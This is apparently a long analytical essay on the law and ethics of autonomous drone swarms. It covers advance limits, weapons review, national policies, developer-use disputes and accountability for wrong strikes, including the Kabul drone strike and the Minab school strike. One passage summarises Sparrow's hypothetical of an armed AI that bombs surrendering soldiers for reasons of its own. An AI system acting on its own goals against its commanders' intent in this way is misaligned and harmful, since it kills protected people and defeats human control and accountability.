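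### Limits set before launch

When jamming prevents human approval, any control has to come from limits that people set in advance. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the diplomats negotiating on these weapons, lists components of human control in their draft text. They include limits on scale, target type, time, space and number of engagements, and a guarantee that only a human can change the system's targets and mission settings.

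Some limits reduce the number of wrong strikes, others raise the share of strikes that are correct, and a few do both. The figures in the table are calculated from the invented error rates in the previous section and rounded to whole vehicles.

| Limit | Launchers attacked | Other vehicles attacked | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| At most ten attacks | 5 | 5 | 49% |
| Smaller box with all 20 launchers and 200 other vehicles | 19 | 2 | 90% |
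| Same smaller box, but with only two launchers in it | 2 | 2 | 49% |
| Smaller box with all 20 launchers, at most ten attacks | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Only launchers raised to fire | 5 | 1 | 83% |

A cap of ten attacks cuts the expected number of wrong strikes from 20 to about five. It doesn't change the share of strikes that are wrong, because the aircraft still draw their ten targets from the same 39 nominations. The cap can also fail if the aircraft keep a shared count and jamming splits them into two groups, since each group may then make ten attacks. The surest way to enforce the cap is to arm only ten of the forty aircraft, which requires no radio link.

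A smaller area makes the strikes more accurate only if it contains a higher proportion of launchers. A quarter of the original box, with five launchers and 500 other vehicles, would still give about 49 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rises to 90 per cent because intelligence officers know where the launchers are. If they are mistaken and only two launchers are in the smaller box, half of the strikes are wrong again.

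The boundary works under jamming as long as the aircraft know where they are. At the original traffic density, 200 vehicles would occupy a box about 6.3 kilometres across. A one-kilometre navigation error would put about a sixth of the search outside this box, compared with a twentieth for the original box, so a smaller box needs more accurate navigation.

A time limit keeps the commander's information from becoming too outdated. If five new vehicles enter the original box every minute, 600 will enter in two hours, adding about six false nominations. In twenty minutes, only 100 will enter, adding about one. A commander who knows that a market opens at nine can also set the mission to end before then. Each aircraft can enforce the limit with its own clock, even if it loses radio contact.

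Limits on target type are weaker, because the recognition software has to enforce them. The order "attack only launchers" already applies to all 39 nominations, but 20 of them are not launchers. A narrower description can help if it uses something that civilian vehicles rarely do. The last row of the table shows the result if the aircraft may attack only launchers raised to fire, assuming that five of the 20 launchers are raised during the mission and that this limit cuts the false positive rate to 0.05 per cent. The aircraft would then leave the other 15 launchers alone, at least until they prepared to fire.

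### Recall and self-deactivation

Limits set at launch cannot reflect what people learn afterwards. A recall order can, but it has to reach the aircraft. If the base can contact one aircraft at the edge of the jamming, that aircraft may be able to relay the order to its neighbours. But if the aircraft are three kilometres apart and their radios have a range of two, the order would go no further. If the order reaches only thirty of the forty aircraft, the other ten will keep attacking. The aircraft must also verify that a recall is genuine, or the enemy could send them home with a fake one.

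With self-deactivation, each aircraft disarms its own warhead, without needing a communications link, when its time runs out, when it leaves its permitted area or when it has been out of contact for too long. An enemy can trigger the last condition by jamming the link, which is also the drawback of an expiring permission. But without that condition, a requirement that people be able to deactivate the weapon is worth little, because they can't do so while the link is jammed.

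Disarming mechanisms can also fail. The CCW's 1996 protocol on mines limits how often this may happen in anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery. No more than one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days, once a backup that makes the mine inert is counted. Among forty warheads, the first rate would leave four live on average, and the second would leave about a 4 per cent chance that any stayed live. An aircraft would have to meet such a standard within minutes rather than months, and testers could measure whether it does.

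### Whether limits amount to control

Armed forces have long relied on limits of this kind. Article 36's paper describes the argument that using ship-mounted missile defences is lawful because the operator understands what the sensor reacts to and decides where and for how long it runs. Longo argues that ethical theories often assume an operator who can always intervene with full awareness, which he considers unrealistic in complex systems. If control required such an operator, many weapons that nobody calls autonomous would also fail the test, including artillery, because a crew cannot call back a shell in flight.

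Article 36 replies that nobody would launch an autonomous weapon without setting some parameters, and that setting them is clearly not enough on its own to count as human control. If it were, every such weapon would be under human control by definition, and requiring human control would rule out none of them.

In general, parameters don't seem to change what a commander knows, but tight enough limits do. If he sends ten armed aircraft for twenty minutes into a fenced military site that scouts have watched all morning, he can list beforehand nearly everything they might hit, which is close to approving the targets himself. In the 400-square-kilometre example, a cap reduces the damage, but he can still forecast only that about half the strikes will go wrong, not which vehicles they will hit.

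A reviewer can test whether human control is real by asking the commander to write down, before launch, every circumstance in which he would call off a strike. The designers then have to show which sensor or limit would respond to each one. Most commanders would list a school bus pulling up beside a launcher, and no limit on number, area, time or target type would stop that strike.

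## Reviewing the system under the law of war and national policy

Before the forty aircraft enter service, a weapons reviewer has to decide whether the law would forbid their use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I places this duty on states that have joined the treaty, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States has not joined, but its defence department requires legal reviews under its own rules. The treaty sets no procedure for the review, and few states publish their reviews.

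A reviewer can start with the bans on specific weapons, such as chemical weapons and blinding lasers. The forty aircraft carry ordinary explosive warheads, so these bans don't cover them. It is harder to decide whether anyone can direct the group at a military objective and limit its effects, and the answer depends on what the reviewer examines.

### One aircraft, the group or the software

A manufacturer will probably submit a single aircraft for review, because that is what it sells. Testers can check the warhead, sensors and steering on one aircraft, but they cannot find failures that occur only in a group, such as two aircraft attacking the same vehicle, one report being counted twice, or a pair cut off by jamming approving its own attack.

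The software version is a better choice because it contains the match threshold, the quorum and the scoring formula. But the same version can behave differently in groups of different sizes. In simulations by Verdoucq and colleagues, twenty drones needed about twice the alignment gain that ten did.

The most useful unit to review is the group in a stated configuration. Article 36 covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", so a review need not be limited to a single machine. The approval would specify the software version, the sensors and warheads, the target profile, the radio conditions, and the minimum and maximum number of aircraft. If losses take the group below the minimum, the aircraft should stop attacking, because nobody has reviewed how a smaller group would behave.

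CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the whole kill chain, the linked steps from sensor to strike, as a weapon system. The review would then cover a program at a distant headquarters that supplies the target list. But a kill chain can extend to satellites, maps and half a dozen databases, which no one could test together. A workable limit is to include only the components that can change which object the group strikes, or when.

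The review also has to cover every mode in the software, because a commander under pressure can change a setting long before a lawyer can complete a second review. According to Just Security, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous.

### Whether anyone can aim the group

The law of war prohibits any use of a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if, in its normal or expected use, its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The law also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and a commander can commit one by using a weapon that is not indiscriminate by nature in the wrong place.

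The ICRC comes close to putting complex swarms in the first category. It argues that emergent behaviour makes a swarm predictable only in terms of probabilities, so a commander could hardly anticipate its effects well enough to direct or limit them. It concludes that such weapons would likely be indiscriminate by nature. However, the passage starts by discussing swarms in general and ends by discussing "machine learning-based" weapons, so it is unclear whether the conclusion covers a swarm with fixed, readable rules.

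The argument also seems too broad, because gunners predict where shells will land in terms of probabilities too. But a gunner's shells scatter around a point he has chosen, whereas the forty aircraft strike wherever a vehicle happens to match the profile. A reviewer could accept that uncertainty in a desert where the only vehicles are launchers. It is therefore hard to call the group unlawful everywhere, and the question becomes which particular attacks would be lawful.

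The choice of target helps the commander because a launcher is a military objective by nature, like a tank or a warship. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts this with a civilian bus that temporarily carries troops but returns to civilian use before the strike. An aircraft looking for such buses would need to detect how each one was being used at that moment. The ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, but diplomats have dropped that restriction from their draft.

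An attack can be unlawful even if the type of target is lawful. With the invented error rates, the aircraft nominate 20 vehicles that are not launchers. The commander can therefore expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes, which makes the attack indiscriminate by the ICRC's standard. Skipping the tests that revealed the error rate wouldn't solve the problem, because the ICRC also considers it indiscriminate to activate a weapon without knowing what else might trigger it.

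A target profile that described soldiers instead of launchers would raise another problem, because the law forbids conducting an attack on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC warns that a swarm unable to recognise surrender or wounds could break this rule by striking many people who had already stopped fighting.

### The case that existing law is enough

Many lawyers think the ICRC asks for more certainty than the law requires. In *"Out of the Loop"* (2013), the American law-of-war specialists Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves, and that even one that could not tell soldiers from civilians might be lawful where there were no civilians. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* similarly holds that the rules on attacks bind people rather than weapons, so a weapon does not have to make legal judgements. A commander has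 to judge reasonably, on the information available, whether using it in the expected conditions would be lawful.

On this view, commanders have never needed to foresee each individual strike, and every kind of attack sometimes goes wrong. States are already bound by rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and have a duty to review new weapons. If a swarm can't meet those rules in a town, existing law already forbids using it there, and no new treaty is needed.

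The ICRC agrees with much of this. It says its recommendations are grounded in existing law and that a rigorous review should already lead to many of the limits it wants. It adds that a treaty would make the limits clearer, because states disagree about what the law requires. It also wants some rules that go beyond existing law.

The difference matters most for missions with a few expected errors. In the original box, about half the strikes hit the wrong vehicle, and a reasonable commander probably could not accept that under either view. If scouts have found no civilian vehicles in an area, both sides could accept the attack. But in the smaller box with all 20 launchers and 200 other vehicles, the aircraft would hit 19 launchers and two other vehicles. The ICRC would object because the commander expects civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. A lawyer on the other side could reply that an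 attack by pilots might produce as many mistakes.

That reply depends on evidence about how the system's error rate compares with that of pilots. The law sets no maximum error rate, so a reviewer who accepts two wrong strikes out of 21 should record the reason and the error rate of pilots against similar targets.

### Judging proportionality before anyone knows the place

The person who activates the aircraft has to judge proportionality, because nobody makes a judgement after that. Lawyers disagree about whether that person is judging the whole mission as one attack or each strike as a separate one. The ICRC treats each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. It compares this timing with the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several rules when soldiers lay a mine rather than when somebody steps on it.

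The choice can change the result. Suppose one launcher in ten stands beside a bus or house with 20 civilians inside, and the others have nobody near them. If the aircraft strike 19 launchers, they endanger about 38 civilians, an average of two per launcher, which a commander might find acceptable. But about 17 of the strikes endanger nobody, and about two endanger 20 people each, which he might well consider excessive if he saw them. Under the ICRC's approach, he may not launch the group if he expects those two strikes to be disproportionate.

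Several states, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States, assess military advantage across an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this when the strikes serve to destroy a single larger objective, such as an air-defence system, and the attack has definite limits. If the 20 launchers belong to one missile brigade, the commander can count each strike's contribution to disabling the brigade. He must still consider the bus and any foreseeable indirect harm, for example if one of the misidentified lorries is carrying chlorine to a waterworks.

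The value of a strike also changes during the mission. A launcher that has fired its last missile may be a much less valuable target than one about to fire, but both match the profile.

Designers could have each aircraft hold its fire when it detects people near the target. Schmitt and Thurnher thought commanders could set the maximum civilian harm for each type of target in advance. This might stop the strike beside the bus, if the sensors can detect the people inside. The commander would still need to set the limit low, because he wouldn't know in advance how much a particular launcher mattered.

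### Calling off an attack

Attackers must do everything feasible to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive. When the enemy jams the link to the forty aircraft, no person can see the target, so on a narrow reading nothing becomes apparent and no one breaks the rule. Under that reading, an armed force could avoid the duty by building weapons that send no information to their operators.

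The ICRC rejects that result. It argues that instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions by themselves, and that designers must let the user monitor the weapon and deactivate it in time. If they can't, the weapon needs an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup. Using an autonomous weapon also can't excuse omitting a precaution that another feasible weapon would have allowed. A reviewer should therefore ask what other weapon could attack the launchers while a person monitored it.

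A commander may be able to justify being unable to cancel an attack. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones, and sending a crewed aircraft might get the crew killed. But the armed force expected jamming when it bought the aircraft, so the inability to cancel is partly the force's own design choice. The force should have to show why a final onboard check or a relay aircraft wouldn't work.

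In the example, a reviewer could reasonably refuse to approve the group for the original box but approve it under narrower conditions, such as an area without civilian traffic, a twenty-minute mission, a cap on attacks and a tested self-deactivation mechanism. The approval is useful only if the commander receives those conditions with the weapon and the software enforces as many of them as it can.

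### When an update needs a new review

According to the ICRC, states must repeat a review when a modification changes how a weapon functions or what effects it has. Even a small edit can do this. In the earlier calculation, a strict match threshold produced two false nominations and a looser one produced 20, and an engineer could switch between them by editing a single number. Changes to the threshold, the quorum, the scoring formula, the training pictures or the behaviour after a lost link should trigger a review, but fitting a faster battery charger probably shouldn't.

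Frequent updates leave little time for testing. If engineers release a new version every week and testers fly the whole group once a day, seven missions without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of 35 per cent. Testers can save time by proving again that the written limits hold and rerunning a fixed set of recorded images, but neither is a substitute for flying the whole group.

Learning in the field is even harder to review. If engineers retrain the software on new pictures between missions, the result is an ordinary update that can wait for a review. But if the aircraft change their own recognition rules in flight, the software choosing targets is no longer the version that was reviewed. Forty aircraft learning separately could also end up running forty different versions within one mission. Lundgren and Wood think that weapons able to alter their program in real time almost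 certainly cannot undergo the testing that lawful use requires.

When an aircraft marks a square as searched on a shared map, its behaviour changes, but the rule for using the map stays the same, so testers can examine that rule beforehand.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction in force since 8 September 2026. The instruction requires people to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, and it requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. A reviewer could use that record to find out what had changed since the last approval.

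Weapons that shoot down drones now get faster reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a memo signed on 28 September tells approvers to reuse earlier test results and to weigh the risk of delay. The department's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, generally limits legal reviews to 10 days from when the lawyers have the necessary information. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that the defence secretary reissued the memo in November.

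Ten days may be enough to read good evidence on a simple interceptor. The memo also lets the services repeat a weapon's safety review only if its configuration or use changes, or if some other significant change makes it riskier. If officials applied that rule to swarms and treated a swarm of ten aircraft and a swarm of forty as the same configuration, they might never review the larger swarm.

### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

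The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not apply to mines or unarmed platforms. The 2023 revision left the phrase on human judgment unchanged (CNAS, 2023) and added a decision flowchart and a working group but no major new limits, as Breaking Defense reported.

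The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that it allows these weapons to be developed and acquired within existing law, department procedures and ethical principles, and to be sold abroad. Commanders could argue that choosing the box, the profile and the two-hour limit exercises an appropriate level of judgment.

The procedural requirements are stricter. Most weapons that select their own targets need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Drones are exempt as "semi-autonomous" weapons only if, after losing their link, they do not select and attack targets that no operator has chosen. The forty aircraft would select and attack such targets, so they would need senior approval. The deputy defence secretary can waive that approval in urgent cases, but not the legal review.

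The 2023 directive may be revised. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year. No revised directive appears to have been published by December. A reviewer should check the department's official list before relying on the 2023 version.

The memorandum also requires military AI to be designed to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Nobody at the base can do either while the enemy is jamming the forty aircraft. On a more lenient reading, the design could still comply because the base can do both whenever the link works. An updated directive should specify which reading applies.

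Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, asked the defence secretary on 12 June how the department would keep a hurried rewrite of its autonomous weapons policy from weakening safeguards. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he credits the current procedures with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographical area, can be stopped and resist enemy manipulation. He warned that an enemy might deliberately trigger a wrong strike to make a host country restrict American bases. An enemy could try this against the forty aircraft by placing a dummy launcher beside an allied barracks.

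### Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine

British policy has become less absolute. In 2017 the defence ministry said it had no fully autonomous weapons, but it later softened its definition. Lundgren and Wood report that the ministry's 2022 air doctrine still said Britain had no "armed autonomous aircraft systems" and no intention of developing them. A separate AI policy that year opposed weapons without "context-appropriate human involvement", but accepted that people could provide this by setting a weapon's operating limits. The AI policy might allow the forty aircraft, although the air doctrine seems to exclude them.

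In a 2022 paper for the CCW, China called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human control throughout the task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in killing, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon with all five features would be useless to most armies. The forty aircraft stop after two hours and do not learn, so the ban would not cover them. However, China also said that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. Jamming would make that impossible, so the aircraft would not count as acceptable either.

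Russia has argued in the same talks that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide what form human control takes. That position adds no specific prohibition to the general law, which still requires Russia to review new weapons.

Of the five countries, Ukraine has the strictest stated rule for this case. Its defence ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, which would rule out the forty aircraft, although the reported trials in Crimea suggest that the ban has exceptions.

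These are policies and diplomatic positions, which governments can usually change more easily than treaties or statutes. They do not prove what a country's forces do.

### The dispute over AI developers' terms

In 2026 the Pentagon and one of its AI suppliers, Anthropic, disputed whether a developer may restrict military use of its models. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts include language permitting "any lawful use". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

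In a statement in late February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power them. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, but insisted on access to Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about who should set the limit on using AI in weapons.

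The department then blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk (The Next Web, *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*). Anthropic challenged the decision in court. By about 1 October, a US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline listed alongside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The ruling concerned the government's treatment of a supplier and did not settle whether Amodei was right about reliability.

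OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at the end of February. The wording it published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This may exclude very little, because Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment but not human control of each attack.

The June memorandum then made the government's position general policy. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

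The forty aircraft could not consult a large language model in a distant data centre while jammed, but engineers might use one to write the aircraft's software or prepare the target profile. The ban on unapproved modifications helps a reviewer because a supplier could not lawfully change the swarm's behaviour after the review without telling anyone. However, the ban on disabling systems removes a possible safeguard. A developer that discovered a dangerous fault in the recognition software could warn the department, but only the department could ground the aircraft.

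## Deciding who answers for a wrong strike

Suppose a commander sends the forty aircraft into the original box and one of them destroys a bus carrying twenty civilians. The software had matched the bus to the launcher profile, and jamming kept the base from seeing or stopping the strike. Nobody intended to kill the passengers. Their families may want a criminal conviction, an explanation or compensation, and what they would have to prove depends on which they seek and from whom.

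### The operator and the commander

The operator loaded the settings and launched the aircraft on the commander's orders. To convict him of a war crime, a prosecutor would have to prove that he meant to attack civilians or knew that the mission would. A military court could consider a lesser charge, such as dereliction under US military law, which means neglecting a duty that one knew of or should have known of. That might cover an operator who typed in the wrong boundary or dismissed a warning about a camera. A prosecutor would have little to charge him with if he entered everything correctly.

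The commander chose the area, the time and the target profile. If he had deliberately set the profile to match buses, he would be as guilty as if he had fired on the bus himself, because the aircraft would be his weapon. It is harder to decide who is responsible when the strike is a mistake.

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have read the quoted phrase as requiring near certainty, so knowingly taking a risk is usually not enough.

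At the error rates given in the earlier sections, the aircraft would nominate about 20 vehicles that were not launchers. If the commander had read this and knew that most vehicles in the box were civilian, he could be practically certain of hitting some civilian vehicle. A prosecutor could argue that this meets Article 30 even though the commander could not have known which vehicle it would be. With two independent inspections, the average falls to 0.2 wrong vehicles per mission and the chance of hitting at least one is about 18 per cent, which is a known risk but well short of certainty.

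Even in the first case, the commander has a good defence, because the statute criminalises intentionally directing an attack against civilians and he directed his at launchers. The prosecutor could instead allege that he knew the attack would cause clearly excessive civilian harm, but would then have to prove both the military advantage and the civilian harm he expected. No international court is known to have ruled on such a case.

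Other courts have accepted a lower standard. In its 2003 judgment on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for attacks on civilians. Under a standard based on knowledge, a commander who never asks for the error rate is safer from prosecution than one who reads it. A recklessness standard reduces that advantage, though a prosecutor must still show that the commander was aware of some serious risk.

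### Command responsibility without a guilty subordinate

Article 28 of the statute looks more promising because it requires less knowledge. A military commander can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under his effective control if he knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit those crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

However, command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. The ICC can try only human beings, and an aircraft has no intent, so its destruction of the bus is not such a crime. The commander's duty to punish also makes little sense here, because grounding the aircraft or having its software corrected is not a punishment.

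Article 28 still applies when the commander's subordinates are human. If a junior officer knowingly extended the swarm's attack area over a market and the commander ignored reports of it, the officer would have committed a crime and the commander would have failed to act. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that law has long dealt with people who direct others to do wrong, and that its doctrines could close some of the supposed gaps. Legislators could also make it an offence to deploy an autonomous weapon negligently, without pretending that the aircraft is a subordinate.

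### The weapons reviewer and the developer

A reviewer who approved the aircraft knowing that the tests had left out buses may have broken a professional duty. Proving it would take the review file, which most states keep secret. Proving that the reviewer assisted a war crime is much harder, because the Rome Statute generally requires an assistant to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and carelessly approving a weapon doesn't meet that requirement.

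The same requirement protects most developers from criminal charges. The families might sue the company instead, arguing that the recognition software was defective. In the United States, the company would have two strong defences.

One defence for contractors comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which a Marine helicopter co-pilot drowned because his escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. If the Pentagon had approved a false positive rate of 1 per cent and the software achieved it, the company could probably rely on this defence, unless it had hidden a test in which the software flagged one bus in ten as a target.

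The other defence is that the injury arose from combat. US law lets people sue the government for some injuries but not for those arising from combatant activities in wartime, and courts have extended this exclusion to contractors. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the United States and the makers of the ship's Aegis air-defence system, but a federal appeals court dismissed both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). The Supreme Court took up the limits of contractors' protection in *Hencely v. Fluor* in its 2025–26 term, so lawyers need to check older rulings against that case.

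If the company lied about its error rate, the government could sue it for fraud. The damages would go mainly to the government rather than to the families.

### The state

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if they exceed their orders and no individual is found guilty. If their conduct breaks international law, the state owes full reparation. The families' government would have to prove whose aircraft struck the bus and which obligation the attack broke. This should be possible for the original box, because the state expected civilian vehicles to trigger strikes and may have had a weapon that people could supervise.

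A narrower mission would be harder to challenge. If scouts had watched the area all morning and the bus arrived unexpectedly, the state could say that it took every feasible precaution. A state that makes an honest and reasonable mistake breaks no rule and owes no compensation.

This principle is hard to enforce. National courts usually grant foreign armed forces immunity, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran took the airliner case to that court in 1989. The United States settled in 1996, agreeing to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

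### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that new laws or courts would not fully solve the problem. Traditionally, a machine's maker or operator is held responsible for what it does. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this becomes unfair when the machine learns, because nobody can predict its future behaviour, even in principle. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which no one can justly be held responsible.

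The philosopher Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots*. He imagined an aircraft with advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own. The programmers may have warned buyers that it could attack wrongly, and they designed it to be able to make choices they didn't expect. The commander's orders influenced its choice but did not determine it. The machine can be punished only if it can suffer in a way that people would take seriously, and such a machine would itself have a moral claim not to be sent to war.

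Sparrow argues that fighting justly requires that somebody can be held responsible for each death. He regards this as the least respect owed to an enemy, and thinks that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Blaming the commander would meet the requirement, but it might be unjust to him. Sparrow therefore concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who make choices that their commanders don't fully control but are too young to be held responsible for those choices.

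This argument fits the strike on the bus poorly. Sparrow's example excluded targeting errors, but the bus was hit because of one. The forty aircraft also follow goals and thresholds that people set, and do not change them in flight. Sparrow accepted that existing autonomous weapons resemble artillery, for which the officer who orders the fire is responsible. Matthias's argument fits better if engineers trained the recognition software, because they could not have predicted that it would mistake this particular bus for a launcher. But they could measure how often it mistakes other vehicles for launchers, and the commander could decide whether that rate was acceptable.

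### Three replies, tested on the bus

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the comparison with child soldiers. They argue that an adult who arms a child is responsible for the killings that follow, just as it is negligent to let a learner driver take a car out alone. A weapon's partial competence therefore does not excuse the people who deploy it.

Simpson and Müller accept a smaller gap, in which perhaps nobody is to blame for a wrong strike. They compare a weapon to a bridge, which engineers build to a required level of reliability, or "tolerance level". If the bridge collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. If it collapses because a driver took a seven-ton lorry over it when it was marked for five, the driver is to blame. But if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a properly built bridge, perhaps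 nobody is. They think the same can be true of a weapon, provided that it puts civilians at less risk than an all-human force would and that the risk is as low as technology allows.

Suppose regulators allow a mission to hit an average of one wrong vehicle. The original mission would hit about 20 on average, so somebody is to blame for the strike on the bus. It could be the authorities for setting no proper standard, the engineers for failing to meet the standard, or the commander for going outside the approved conditions. If a better design met the standard and still hit the bus, Simpson and Müller would accept that nobody was to blame, though compensation might still be due.

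A wrong strike on one bus does not show whether the design met the standard. Simpson and Müller make the same point about a malaria drug that may cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. A single patient who hallucinates does not show whether the drug stays within that limit. If wrong strikes average one per mission and occur independently, about 8 per cent of missions will still hit three or more wrong vehicles. Investigators would need records from many missions and a comparable figure for human pilots. The armed force would probably hold both, and might also have set the standard it was judged by.

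Himmelreich (2019) disputes the premise of the responsibility gap that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. He argues that they do have control, and that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. This is persuasive in the bus case. The commander could have kept the aircraft on the ground, chosen a smaller box or armed only ten of them. He therefore controlled how much risk the passengers faced and can be blamed for imposing too much. But this control doesn't prove he knew they would die, so Himmelreich's argument supports moral responsibility better than it supports a prosecution under Article 30.

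A simpler view is that whoever activates the weapon answers for it. US Directive 3000.09 lends some support to this view by requiring people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. This gives the families a person to question. But suppose the manufacturer had told the commander that the false positive rate was 0.1 per cent when its own tests showed 1 per cent. He would have expected two false nominations instead of 20. He should still have to explain why he launched the mission, but most of the guilt would belong to whoever concealed the tests. A rule based on activation should therefore require an explanation without automatically assigning guilt.

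### What decentralisation adds

Suppose the group counted aircraft 7's report of the bus twice, and aircraft 30 then won the auction and struck. No single aircraft made the whole choice, but none of them could have been responsible even if it had. The commander launched the group as one weapon.

Shared human responsibility is a bigger problem. One company may have supplied the recognition software, another the rule for combining reports, and a third a radio that resends messages when reception is poor. Each product could meet its specification, yet together they could count one resent report as two. A criminal court can't add together what three engineers knew to make one guilty mind. The government can prevent some of this by making one contractor or office responsible for the whole swarm. That contractor or office could hardly call double counting unforeseeable, because engineers have studied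 it for years.

The strike may also destroy the images and messages that investigators need to work out what went wrong. The bus may have looked like a launcher, the group may have counted a report twice, an enemy may have inserted a false report, or someone may have loaded the wrong profile. Each explanation implicates different people, and without the evidence investigators may be unable to tell which is right. A prosecutor who has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt would then probably fail to convict anyone.

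### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Human control does not ensure that anyone is punished. Three days after a bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, a US drone crew followed a white Toyota for about eight hours. The people watching believed it carried explosives. They fired a missile at it in a courtyard and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

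General Kenneth McKenzie, who headed US Central Command, admitted the mistake on 17 September and said he was fully responsible. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people and reviewed the video, which showed a child near the target about two minutes before the launch. He found confirmation bias, poor communication and mistakes in execution, but no violation of law. In December the Pentagon announced that nobody would be disciplined. It had offered the relatives condolence payments and help with relocation.

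In Said's inquiry, investigators could explain the error because they had a human crew to question and a recording of what the crew saw. The inquiry still ended without discipline, so it is hard to blame autonomy for every failure of accountability. A case like the bus could easily end the same way, and investigators would have fewer witnesses and less film to work with.

### The inquiry into the Minab school strike

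The most important recent inquiry concerns a strike in which people used AI to prepare the target list. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The missiles were Tomahawk cruise missiles sent to a chosen place, so they were not autonomous weapons under the definition used here.

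*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation based largely on unnamed officials, describes what the Pentagon's inquiry found. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and no one had ever corrected the targeting database. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the database. Staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven, targeting software made by Palantir, and some expected it to flag outdated information. Work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours it used to take. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had been cut from ten people to one, and no such team checked the site.

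Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence of a fault in its software. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that the targeting platform contained warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". This matters legally because staff who wrongly assumed the software would catch an error may have been negligent, while an official who overrode a specific warning may have been reckless.

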